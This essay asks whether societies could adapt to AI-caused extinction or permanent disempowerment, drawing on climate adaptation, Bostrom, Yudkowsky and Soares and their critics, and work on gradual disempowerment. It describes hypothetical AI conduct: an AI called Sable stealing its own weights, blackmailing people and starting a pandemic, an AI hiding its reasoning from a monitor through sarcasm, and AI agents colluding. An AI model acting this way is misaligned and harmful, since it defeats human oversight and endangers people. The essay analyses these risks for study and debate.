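# Why extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI would leave no room for adaptation

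## What adaptation means and what it requires

Adaptation means changing a society so that a danger does less harm, while taking the source of the danger as given. Societies have coped with many new technologies this way. The blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Carmakers fitted seatbelts and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and drink-driving became less acceptable. These changes took decades, and many people died in the meantime.

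Some people argue that humanity could not adapt to the worst outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If AI caused human extinction, or permanently took away people's power over their future, nobody would be left who could respond. Critics reply that failures would come in visible steps, or that people could win back lost power. Judging between these views requires a clear idea of what adaptation involves and which outcomes would end it. Climate policy has an older and more careful vocabulary for adaptation than the debate about AI does.

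### Adaptation in climate policy

Climate policy distinguishes mitigation from adaptation. In mitigation, governments and companies cut net emissions of carbon dioxide so that less warming occurs. Adaptation deals with the warming that still occurs, as when a town builds flood defences or farmers switch crops. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines adaptation in human societies as adjustment to "actual or expected climate and its effects".

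"Actual or expected" covers both reactive and proactive adaptation (the IPCC also calls the latter anticipatory). A town adapts reactively when it raises its sea wall after a flood, and proactively when it raises the wall because forecasters expect higher seas. Proactive adaptation costs money before any loss occurs, and its benefits may take a decade or more to show.

Adaptation also has limits. By the IPCC's definition, an actor reaches a limit when it can no longer protect its objectives from intolerable risk by adapting. The limit is soft if options may exist but are currently out of reach, and hard if no adaptive action would be enough. Soft limits result mostly from a lack of money, workable institutions and suitable policies, so more funding or better government could move them. According to the IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers*, households on some low-lying coasts in Australasia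 and on small islands have reached soft limits, and some warm-water coral reefs have reached hard limits.

In both examples, people remain after the limit is reached. A household that cannot defend its home might still move. People who lose a reef can look for another livelihood and cut emissions to save other reefs. Extinction would be a harder limit than either because it would remove the actor along with the actor's objectives.

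### From an AI system to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the climate distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI. Its counterpart to mitigation is the "capability-modifying" intervention, or more plainly, prevention, which changes what AI systems people build and how those systems spread. Adaptation reduces the damage from AI systems without changing which systems people build or how they spread.

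They give three reasons why prevention is not enough. First, training gets cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more and smaller groups can build a given capability, and governments would struggle to watch them all. Second, safeguards fail because some developers leave them out, some users remove them, and thieves can steal models. Third, prevention also blocks legitimate uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology frustrates medical students as well as would-be bioterrorists. These are good reasons to adapt to dangers that grow as more people gain access to a capability. They do not show that adaptation would work against a danger that could end everything in a single event, and the paper does not claim that it would.

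In this framework, harm arises through a chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the chain with spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message tailored to one person. The table lists each step of their example and the interventions that could break the chain just before it.

| Step | The phishing example | How people could intervene |
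|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal messages | Prevention: train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, among them a cybercriminal | Prevention: release the model in stages; cut off customers who misuse it |
| Use | The criminal automates phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoid: make staff names and contact details hard to find |
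| Initial harm | The messages work, and the criminal gets into the company's sensitive files | Defend: train staff to spot phishing; let very few people open those files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result | Remedy: keep misleading documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files are worth less |

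The first two rows are prevention and the other three are adaptation. Criminal penalties fit less neatly than the rest because courts sentence a phisher after the crime. The framework puts them under "avoid" because their main use is to deter future phishing.

The blog post, a plainer account by one of the paper's authors, describes a version in which the criminal simply steals money. Insurance or compensation can then repay victims some or all of what they lost, but only if the victims are alive to receive the money and an institution still has money to pay.

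Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In their scenario, companies, governments and armies intend no harm but hand more and more high-stakes decisions to AI because it seems to decide better or faster, and in time people can no longer check the results. Regulators could avoid this by limiting automation in critical roles, and laws requiring a human in the loop would be a defence. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. That would work only while the agencies could still enforce their orders, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that a loss of control could end in an existential catastrophe.

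### The adaptive cycle

Adapting well means repeating a cycle of three steps. In the first, people identify and assess a risk. For phishing, testers might check before a new model's release how convincingly it writes to a named employee, and companies might report break-ins after it. Bernardi and colleagues want such information as early as possible, even before a developer has trained the model, because that leaves more time to act.

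In the second step, people look for responses and compare them. The company might compare training its staff with buying software that flags suspicious messages. Controlled trials and modelling can help show which works better, but people also have to weigh the drawbacks of each, including those for people who use the same AI for good purposes. In the third step, people put a response into practice and measure whether it works. If trained staff still open the messages, the company changes the training or drops it, and the cycle starts again.

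Resilience is a society's capacity to keep this cycle going, including by withstanding shocks and recovering from them. Researchers have begun trying to measure it. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose scoring countries on the background conditions that expose them to harm, their ability to cope immediately after a shock, and their ability to adjust in the longer term. They tried the method on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, and found gaps worth closing, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies. But they found it hard to tell whether the country was resilient enough, because there is no agreed standard for resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the method to measure what companies contribute to resilience against the risks of agentic AI, systems that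 carry out tasks with little supervision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found little concrete evidence that resilience measures are effective against AI risks. Many are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated, and the report's examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI. So for now, confidence that societies will adapt to AI is based on how they have handled other dangers, such as cars and cigarettes, which developed far more slowly.

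### What the cycle needs

Somebody has to carry out each step of the cycle, so adaptation needs people who survive the harm, can see it, can agree on a response, and have the means and time to act on it.

Adaptation first requires that whoever has to adapt still exists, which is so obvious that discussions of adaptation rarely state it. Climate researchers come close when they ask "who or what adapts?", a question that the IPCC's *Working Group II* took up in its 2001 assessment. It answered that a landless household, a water company and a national government respond differently because they have different information, interests and resources. That answer assumes that all three will still exist.

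The first step is to notice the harm, and AI makes this difficult. A company cannot limit the damage from stolen files if it never learns of the theft. Even when people notice damage, they may not trace it to AI, because AI's role is often far more indirect than that of cigarettes in lung disease.

Adaptation also requires agreement, because a society can have everything it needs and still fail to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a society that keeps its equipment, expertise and knowledge but can no longer get them where they are needed. Broken communications, political conflict or false information during an emergency could cause this. In the phishing case, the company, the police and the security services may have to act together, perhaps across several countries.

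The means of adaptation include money, skilled people and effective authority. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the right to shut an AI system down but no acceptable way of keeping essential services running without it. Such an organisation is formally in control, but it may hesitate until the chance to act has gone.

Bernardi and colleagues worry most about time. Societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with old ones. The authors add that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even for a while. Having more time can make up for other shortages. A company that is slow to agree on a response to a theft may still manage if the thief is slow to find a buyer. Preparation also helps, because people who have rehearsed a response need less time to carry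 it out.

Shortages of agreement, means or time seem to be soft limits as long as people are alive and still have some power, because they can raise money, repair institutions and try again. Nobody can try again after extinction, so only proactive adaptation could help against it. Proactive adaptation usually relies partly on studying past failures, as when a company improves its phishing defences by studying the attacks that got through. Nobody would be left to study an extinction, so people would have to learn beforehand from tests and smaller failures, and hope that these resemble the actual threat closely enough.

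### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that people tend to conflate in public debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would call such outcomes terminal rather than endurable.

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions of people would not be extinction if some survived. People are spread so widely that anyone who argues a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

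Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, even if some people survive. Rebuilding does not have to restore today's institutions or technology. A long collapse is not necessarily irreversible, because societies might stay poor and disorganised for centuries and still be able to recover.

Permanent disempowerment means that people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of getting it back. This could happen without a disaster, and people might even stay numerous and prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines does not count if people could still take those decisions back, however heavily they depend on the machines.

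Even severe harm can leave room for adaptation. A wrecked power grid, a financial collapse or a war that AI helped to start could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors who could see what had happened and respond. Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery by any route, and support that explanation with more than evidence that the harm would be great.

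Sienicki and Sienicki put the distinction between catastrophe and endpoint into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

This formula is only a way to organise the risk. The paper gives no numbers for it, but invented ones show how it works. If the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and Q is 90 per cent, the first term is 1 per cent. Prevention can cut that to 0.5 per cent by halving the chance of the catastrophe, and better resilience can do the same by raising Q to 95 per cent.

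However, safety measures that mainly prevent milder catastrophes would lower Q even as they reduced total risk, because the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average. Q also covers all three endpoints, so a society that kept its people alive but permanently lost its power would not count as having avoided them.

The last term covers endpoints that people reach without any such catastrophe, especially a slow and permanent loss of power. A society that adapts only after a catastrophe does nothing to reduce that term.

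## The case that an AI takeover would leave no one able to respond

The distinction between terminal and endurable outcomes comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (whether they threaten one person, a local group or all of humanity) and intensity (how badly they would affect each person in that group). People can recover from an endurable event, or at least find ways of coping with its effects. A terminal event kills them, or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they want. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal.

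Endurable events can still be horrific. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. Such an empire could still be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. Genocide and permanent enslavement are also local terminal risks. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but Bostrom does not think it would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

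People have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. Bostrom's examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics. These have happened many times, so survivors could work out what had gone wrong and adapt. Seatbelts and speed limits, which helped reduce road deaths, came after decades of crashes. A global terminal event would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Bostrom therefore considers a purely reactive approach unworkable for existential risks. People have to foresee these risks and pay for precautions before seeing any harm.

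He allows a partial exception for dangers that also come in milder forms. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But most serious existential risks have no precedent. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The test would settle the question, but if they were right, no one would survive to learn from it.

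In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the argument and warned that acting early would be difficult. People would have to anticipate a danger, win support for action against a harm that was still hypothetical, and get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time". He thinks few institutions can do this consistently, and that clumsy attempts could increase the total risk if governments used speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties.

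The calculations behind the precautions can also be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in a thousand analyses of this kind has a serious flaw. Most of the real risk may then come from the chance that this analysis is flawed. With ordinary dangers, failures expose such mistakes and people can correct them, but after an AI takeover no one would be able to.

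David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, applies this reasoning to AI (Krueger 2026). He also runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. In January 2026 he answered a survey for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, a study about how people could become more resilient as AI changes their lives. He objected that the questions assumed humans would continue to exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changes course. He thinks extinction could follow, suddenly or gradually, and that it could be more likely than not. "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct," he wrote, and he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

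A scheme to retrain workers would be useless after an extinction, but it would still help them if people survive. Even if the chance of extinction were 60 per cent, the scheme would keep at least 40 per cent of its expected benefit, plus any good it did beforehand. Krueger's point is therefore a reason to put preventing extinction first, but not to abandon everything else. He accepts that measures short of a ban may reduce the risk, though not to a level he would find acceptable.

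### The argument in three steps

The argument about adaptation can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adaptation needs agents who have the power to respond.
2. A completed AI takeover removes either the agents or their power.
3. So adaptation cannot answer a completed AI takeover.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since somebody has to do the adapting. After a takeover, the AI systems could conceivably do this themselves, for instance by keeping the surviving people fed and healthy. But people would then depend on systems they could no longer stop, and they would have no response of their own if that help ended.

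The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which can look stronger than it is. If "completed" just means that nobody can respond any more, the second premise is true by definition too, and we learn nothing from the argument about what a real AI would do. The premise is informative only if it means that AI systems that started to take over would succeed everywhere and keep their power for good. That could be false, because a takeover attempt might fail halfway, succeed in only some countries, or succeed everywhere and later collapse, as Bostrom's ten-year empire does.

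Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why AI systems would hold on to power better than human conquerors have. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make a global regime impossible to overthrow. AI systems that had taken over could presumably use the same methods. The explanation is much easier in the case of extinction, because no one would be left to overthrow them. This may be why the sudden version of the argument relies so heavily on extinction.

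Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only what people could do after a takeover was complete, not what they could do beforehand. Proactive adaptation, such as better security at biology laboratories, might stop an AI system from getting hold of a dangerous virus and so prevent it from completing a takeover. Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI agree that preparation is worthwhile. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urges people to prepare now so that they can make use of any warning shots that come.

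### When there are no outsiders

Climate adaptation shows that whether anyone can respond to a disaster depends on its scope. If the rising sea is about to make an island uninhabitable and no wall the islanders could build would save their homes, they have reached a hard limit. But governments elsewhere can take them in, pay them compensation and cut emissions so that other islands last longer. Even if all the islanders died, which would be a local terminal outcome, outsiders could find out what had happened and protect the next island.

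A loss that reached everyone would leave no outsiders to send money or ships, and no next island to protect. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history. That difference is also enormous for adaptation, because one per cent of today's population, about 83 million people, could investigate the war, rebuild and make new rules.

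An AI takeover could leave no one able to respond even if it happened in stages, as long as it reached the last group of people before they could act on what had happened to the first. If AI systems took over one country after another over several years, the later countries could cut their networks, shut down similar systems and share what they learned. So the argument is strongest for a takeover that is fast, or one that people don't notice until it is nearly finished.

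### Why there might be no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect this kind of takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. To support this, they have to show both that a superintelligence would win and that people could not learn enough beforehand to make it safe.

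AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting humanity to lose to AI. Developers train an AI by rewarding its outward behaviour, and have no direct way to choose the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, yet people now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which supplies none. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up with goals that match human wishes in training but not elsewhere. It could harm people without hating them, much as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land and not out of ill will towards the animals.

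An AI could start by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it. It might then break into the computers that run power grids and other infrastructure, and eventually control robots of its own. It could think faster than people, work without rest and copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about 20 years to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, though they do not claim to know how. Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will play against a human champion, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because chess players start with equal forces, but people would start with nearly all the armies, laboratories and power stations.

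In the book's account, too, nobody has time to react. Albergotti (2025), summarising it for the news site Semafor in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, writes that it would be too late to save humanity before people realised what was happening, and that the world is so networked that no kill switch could stop the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a long war like the one in *The Terminator*.

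They think people could not learn enough in advance because of a gap between what they call "Before" and "After". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, explains this gap. In Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so its developers can watch it fail and fix what went wrong. In After, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align the AI, meaning give it goals compatible with human survival, while they are still in Before. The alignment then has to hold in After, where they cannot test it first because a failed test would kill them.

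Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country, after a trial as mock dictator of a town. The trial is a poor test because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job, and he can't send the army to intimidate parliament. If Bob bullies the town, people can reject him. But if he behaves well, he may be a decent man or he may be waiting for real power, so the trial can't show that he is safe.

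Researchers could improve the trial by looking inside the AI and trying to predict what it would do with a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, which researchers could have tested only while the AI was too weak to take over. The AI might change a great deal as it became a superintelligence, or build successors that worked differently inside.

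Developers could also trick a weaker AI into believing it could seize power, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares say the developers would then be training an AI dim enough to fall for the trick. A more capable AI might find a real escape route and understand it in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar worry about having several superintelligences police each other. People could rehearse the scheme with weaker systems, but they would get only one attempt with systems that could kill everyone.

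This may seem to demand an unreasonable amount of caution, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the situation is unfair. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if it fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have made many successful predictions, but the mission would still have failed because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have needed extraordinary courage to refuse permission because of them. In this example, the evidence from Before does contain the warning, but its importance is hard to recognise.

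Space probes are a more hopeful comparison. Engineers cannot fully reproduce the conditions of a distant mission on Earth, but they sometimes succeed at the first attempt because they have robust tools and strong theories. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research has no comparable tools or theories. A team that loses a probe can also usually learn something about the fault and build another, which no one could do after an AI takeover.

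Nobody knows which advance in AI would be the fatal one. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which rival AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company five times as much money as the last, from $10 billion up to $1.25 trillion, but if anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are not sure the next rung is the fatal one, but they argue that companies that keep climbing while unsure will eventually reach it.

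Suppose each new rung has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal (an invented figure). The chance of surviving ten rungs is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and the chance of surviving 20 is about 12 per cent. Anyone who never stops climbing will almost certainly die, even though each rung might look like a good bet on its own.

The result is very different if the risk falls with each rung. If the first rung carries a 10 per cent risk and each later rung half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving the whole climb levels off at about 81 per cent, however long the ladder is. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on whether work on today's AI systems makes the next ones safer.

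### Does gradual progress give people more tries?

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, but thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that we get only "one shot" depends on a sudden leap in ability that they hardly defend. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, the systems that come just before a superintelligence will resemble it, so researchers could study and correct their failures and would have more than one try. She notes that progress so far has followed fairly predictable trends, and that AI has spent longer than Yudkowsky once expected between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein.

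In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Lawfare, 2025), Jakub Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could put humanity past the point of no return. Without such a break, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

Collier reports that Yudkowsky has replied that his argument does not need a fast leap. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement, uses nuclear fission to explain part of the reasoning. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows if each leads to slightly more than one. A tiny, smooth change in the material can therefore make the difference between a harmless lump and an explosion. AI might also improve smoothly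 and still cross a threshold beyond which it could defeat humanity.

This shows that smooth progress does not rule out a sudden change in danger. It does not show that AI has such a threshold, or that researchers would fail to see it coming. Physicists can measure how close a reactor is to a self-sustaining chain reaction. AI developers cannot tell how close they are to a threshold, if one exists, because they have no equivalent measurement. Better tests of what AI systems can do might provide one.

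Max Harms, who works at MIRI but did not write the book, replied more directly in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares superintelligence with an asteroid that astronomers have only just spotted. Humanity has spacecraft and relevant experience, but it gets only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone. By the same reasoning, people would learn something from an AI's failed takeover attempt, but they would not gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms agrees with Collier that a long period of slow progress would help, but he does not think it would give humanity a second chance.

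Harms and Collier seem to mean different things by "one shot". Harms means that nobody can retry after a fatal failure, which is true of any terminal outcome by definition. Collier is asking how much people can learn before the attempt that counts. A crew that had deflected nine smaller asteroids would still have only one chance with the tenth, but much better odds than a beginner. To show that humanity will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that practice in Before will not be good enough. The examples of Bob and the Newtonian delivery support that claim, but the asteroid example does not.

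A commenter on Harms's essay gave an example of how safeguards could fail even without a leap. In it, a humourless overseer reads an AI's reasoning and blocks anything sinister. If the AI gradually learns to use sarcasm, its words may still look harmless while their meaning changes. Each step is small, and the overseer notices nothing. This example makes the Before and After gap more plausible under gradual progress, although people could also look for this kind of drift and replace the overseer.

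The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Collier conceded that the review went too far in treating runaway self-improvement as essential to the book's case, but maintained that the case for certain doom needs some radical discontinuity. Harms agreed that the book does not prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and Collier would accept that the chance of this is unacceptably high. That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the odds. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Albergotti cites a survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5 per cent.

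### Would the takeover succeed completely?

Even a superintelligence with hostile goals might not win. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and uses the book's story to show how many obstacles an AI might face. In the story, a company trains an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs it in secret, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Sable becomes a true superintelligence and builds microscopic self-replicating factories only after that. Kraus sees a chance to stop it at almost every step. Better security could keep Sable from stealing the copy, laboratories could protect themselves, and cheap language models could check other AI systems' outputs and emails for signs of a plot.

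Kraus also finds the world around Sable too passive. The company does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI started the years-long plague. By the start of the story, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Yet hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

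Another doubt is whether an AI could easily develop the weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would get round slow laboratory work by running computer simulations, extracting more from existing data and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make microscopic factories easy to build, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. In the discussion under Harms's essay, Collier says all the biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that an AI could do such work without many rounds of slow experiments.

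This objection is weaker against the takeover itself than it appears. Harms replies that Sable doesn't use such factories until it controls the planet, and that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately limited its self-improvement until then. But the pandemic comes earlier, so doubts about how quickly an AI could do biology still affect the plot.

Collier adds that no particular level of intelligence is enough to conquer the world, because the outcome also depends on the world. AI systems might be better than human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to defeat everyone by themselves. The outcome would then depend on how people responded, including people with AI systems of their own. Kraus likewise thinks billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people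 would not know how to keep any of those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it would not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale.

These doubts all weaken the second premise, though none refutes it. A takeover could stall or stay incomplete in these ways, leaving people some power to respond. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require every attempt to succeed. If AI systems keep getting stronger, failed attempts are reassuring only if people use the time to improve their defences faster than the attempts do.

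Albergotti objects instead that there is no way to disprove the book's thesis. Nobody can wait for an extinction to find out whether the prediction was right, but researchers can test parts of the argument. They can check whether safety methods that worked on one generation of AI still work on the next, whether AI monitors catch other AI systems that are plotting together, and how far biological research can get without new experiments. Good results would make a completed takeover less likely, even though they would come from Before, when AI could not yet take over.

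Transformer's reviewer asks why a superintelligence would exterminate people after winning. Humans are far more powerful than monkeys and still keep them around, and the reviewer finds no compelling explanation in the book of why AI would treat people differently. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of taking their land for timber and farming. On either view, monkeys' survival depends on people leaving them enough trees, because they cannot stop the loggers or replant a forest.

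## The case that people could survive and still lose the power to respond

People could become as dependent as those monkeys without anyone conquering them. Suppose AI systems did nearly all the work in a country's companies, army and government, and one of the companies began polluting the water. People would survive and notice, and they might agree on what to do, but they would still be unable to adapt. A strike would not slow a factory that had no human workers, and a government that no longer needed the protesters might ignore them.

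*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, explains how this could happen slowly. As in Bernardi and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, companies and governments keep handing more over to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply, but here ordinary people do too. Any one of these decisions may be sensible, but together they could leave people with no influence over the institutions they live under. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people or any sudden leap in AI's abilities.

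### Why societies need people

People steer their societies partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may get even more influence from the fact that economies, cultures and states cannot run without human work and thought. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep a good many people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Past regimes have seized property, abolished rights and committed genocide, but they all needed people, which limited how long they could fail to meet basic needs.

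In the economy, people mostly make things for other people. When the paper appeared, consumer spending made up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and the share of GDP that went to workers had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and they can pay for it because they earn a living too. Earlier machines left people with something else to do. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI might do both. Wages would then stop being the main way money reaches people, and most people would have less to spend. That would weaken strikes, which work only if employers cannot easily replace the strikers, and boycotts, which work only if companies need the boycotters' money.

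Competition pushes companies in this direction. Employers have to pay people minimum wages and social contributions, and people take years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer trained workers and gives companies another reason to automate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers may lose out to other people using AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, so this might not look like replacement at first.

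Wages might also be a poor warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. The model is meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, but in such a world, a government that waited for wages to fall would respond late.

Culture depends on people to adopt ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and beliefs as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ones also need people to spread them, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to die out along with their communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful belief could keep spreading after the people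 it harmed were gone.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could do without human hosts. A more immediate problem is that AI could produce new versions of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media faster than people learn to recognise them. People learned to be wary of the existing versions slowly and painfully.

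Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states became more responsive partly because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government.

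Rentier states give some idea of what happens when this dependence weakens. These states live largely on income such as oil revenue and rely less on taxing their citizens. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It could also need its people even less than an oil state does, because oil states still need human officials and soldiers. AI systems could watch the population, predict protests and break them up, with no human officer who might refuse. They could also draft and apply laws too complicated for people to understand or challenge.

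Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. But Norway's government still taxes its citizens and needs their work. Nobody knows how long a democracy would last if its government didn't need its citizens' taxes or work.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people may live as well as before, or better, but have less and less influence. When it is absolute, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The table gives the paper's main examples.

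| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer through investments, benefits or a basic income, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in niches, while AI systems produce most news, entertainment and teaching material | AI systems produce a culture that people cannot follow, or manipulate people on a large scale |
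| State | Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but votes have little effect on decisions | Governments manage people as a threat or a nuisance, under laws that people cannot understand |

Relative disempowerment is hard to adapt to because people may not notice it. They usually start to respond when they see harm, and here they might see growth, safer streets and better art. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and have strengthened ties between tribes, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. Some of these peoples have nevertheless won back land and legal rights, so a marginal position is not necessarily permanent.

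Absolute disempowerment is easier to notice, but by then people might have little left to bargain with. It could also end in extinction if people could no longer get food or energy. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate in 2024 was an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually give up control in a way that leads to extinction, for instance through pollution, the exhaustion of resources or war. He thinks this would probably happen once automated industries can sustain an economy without people. Extinction of this kind would be slow, so people would have longer to respond than in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, but they would grow weaker over that time.

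### Why one system might not rescue another

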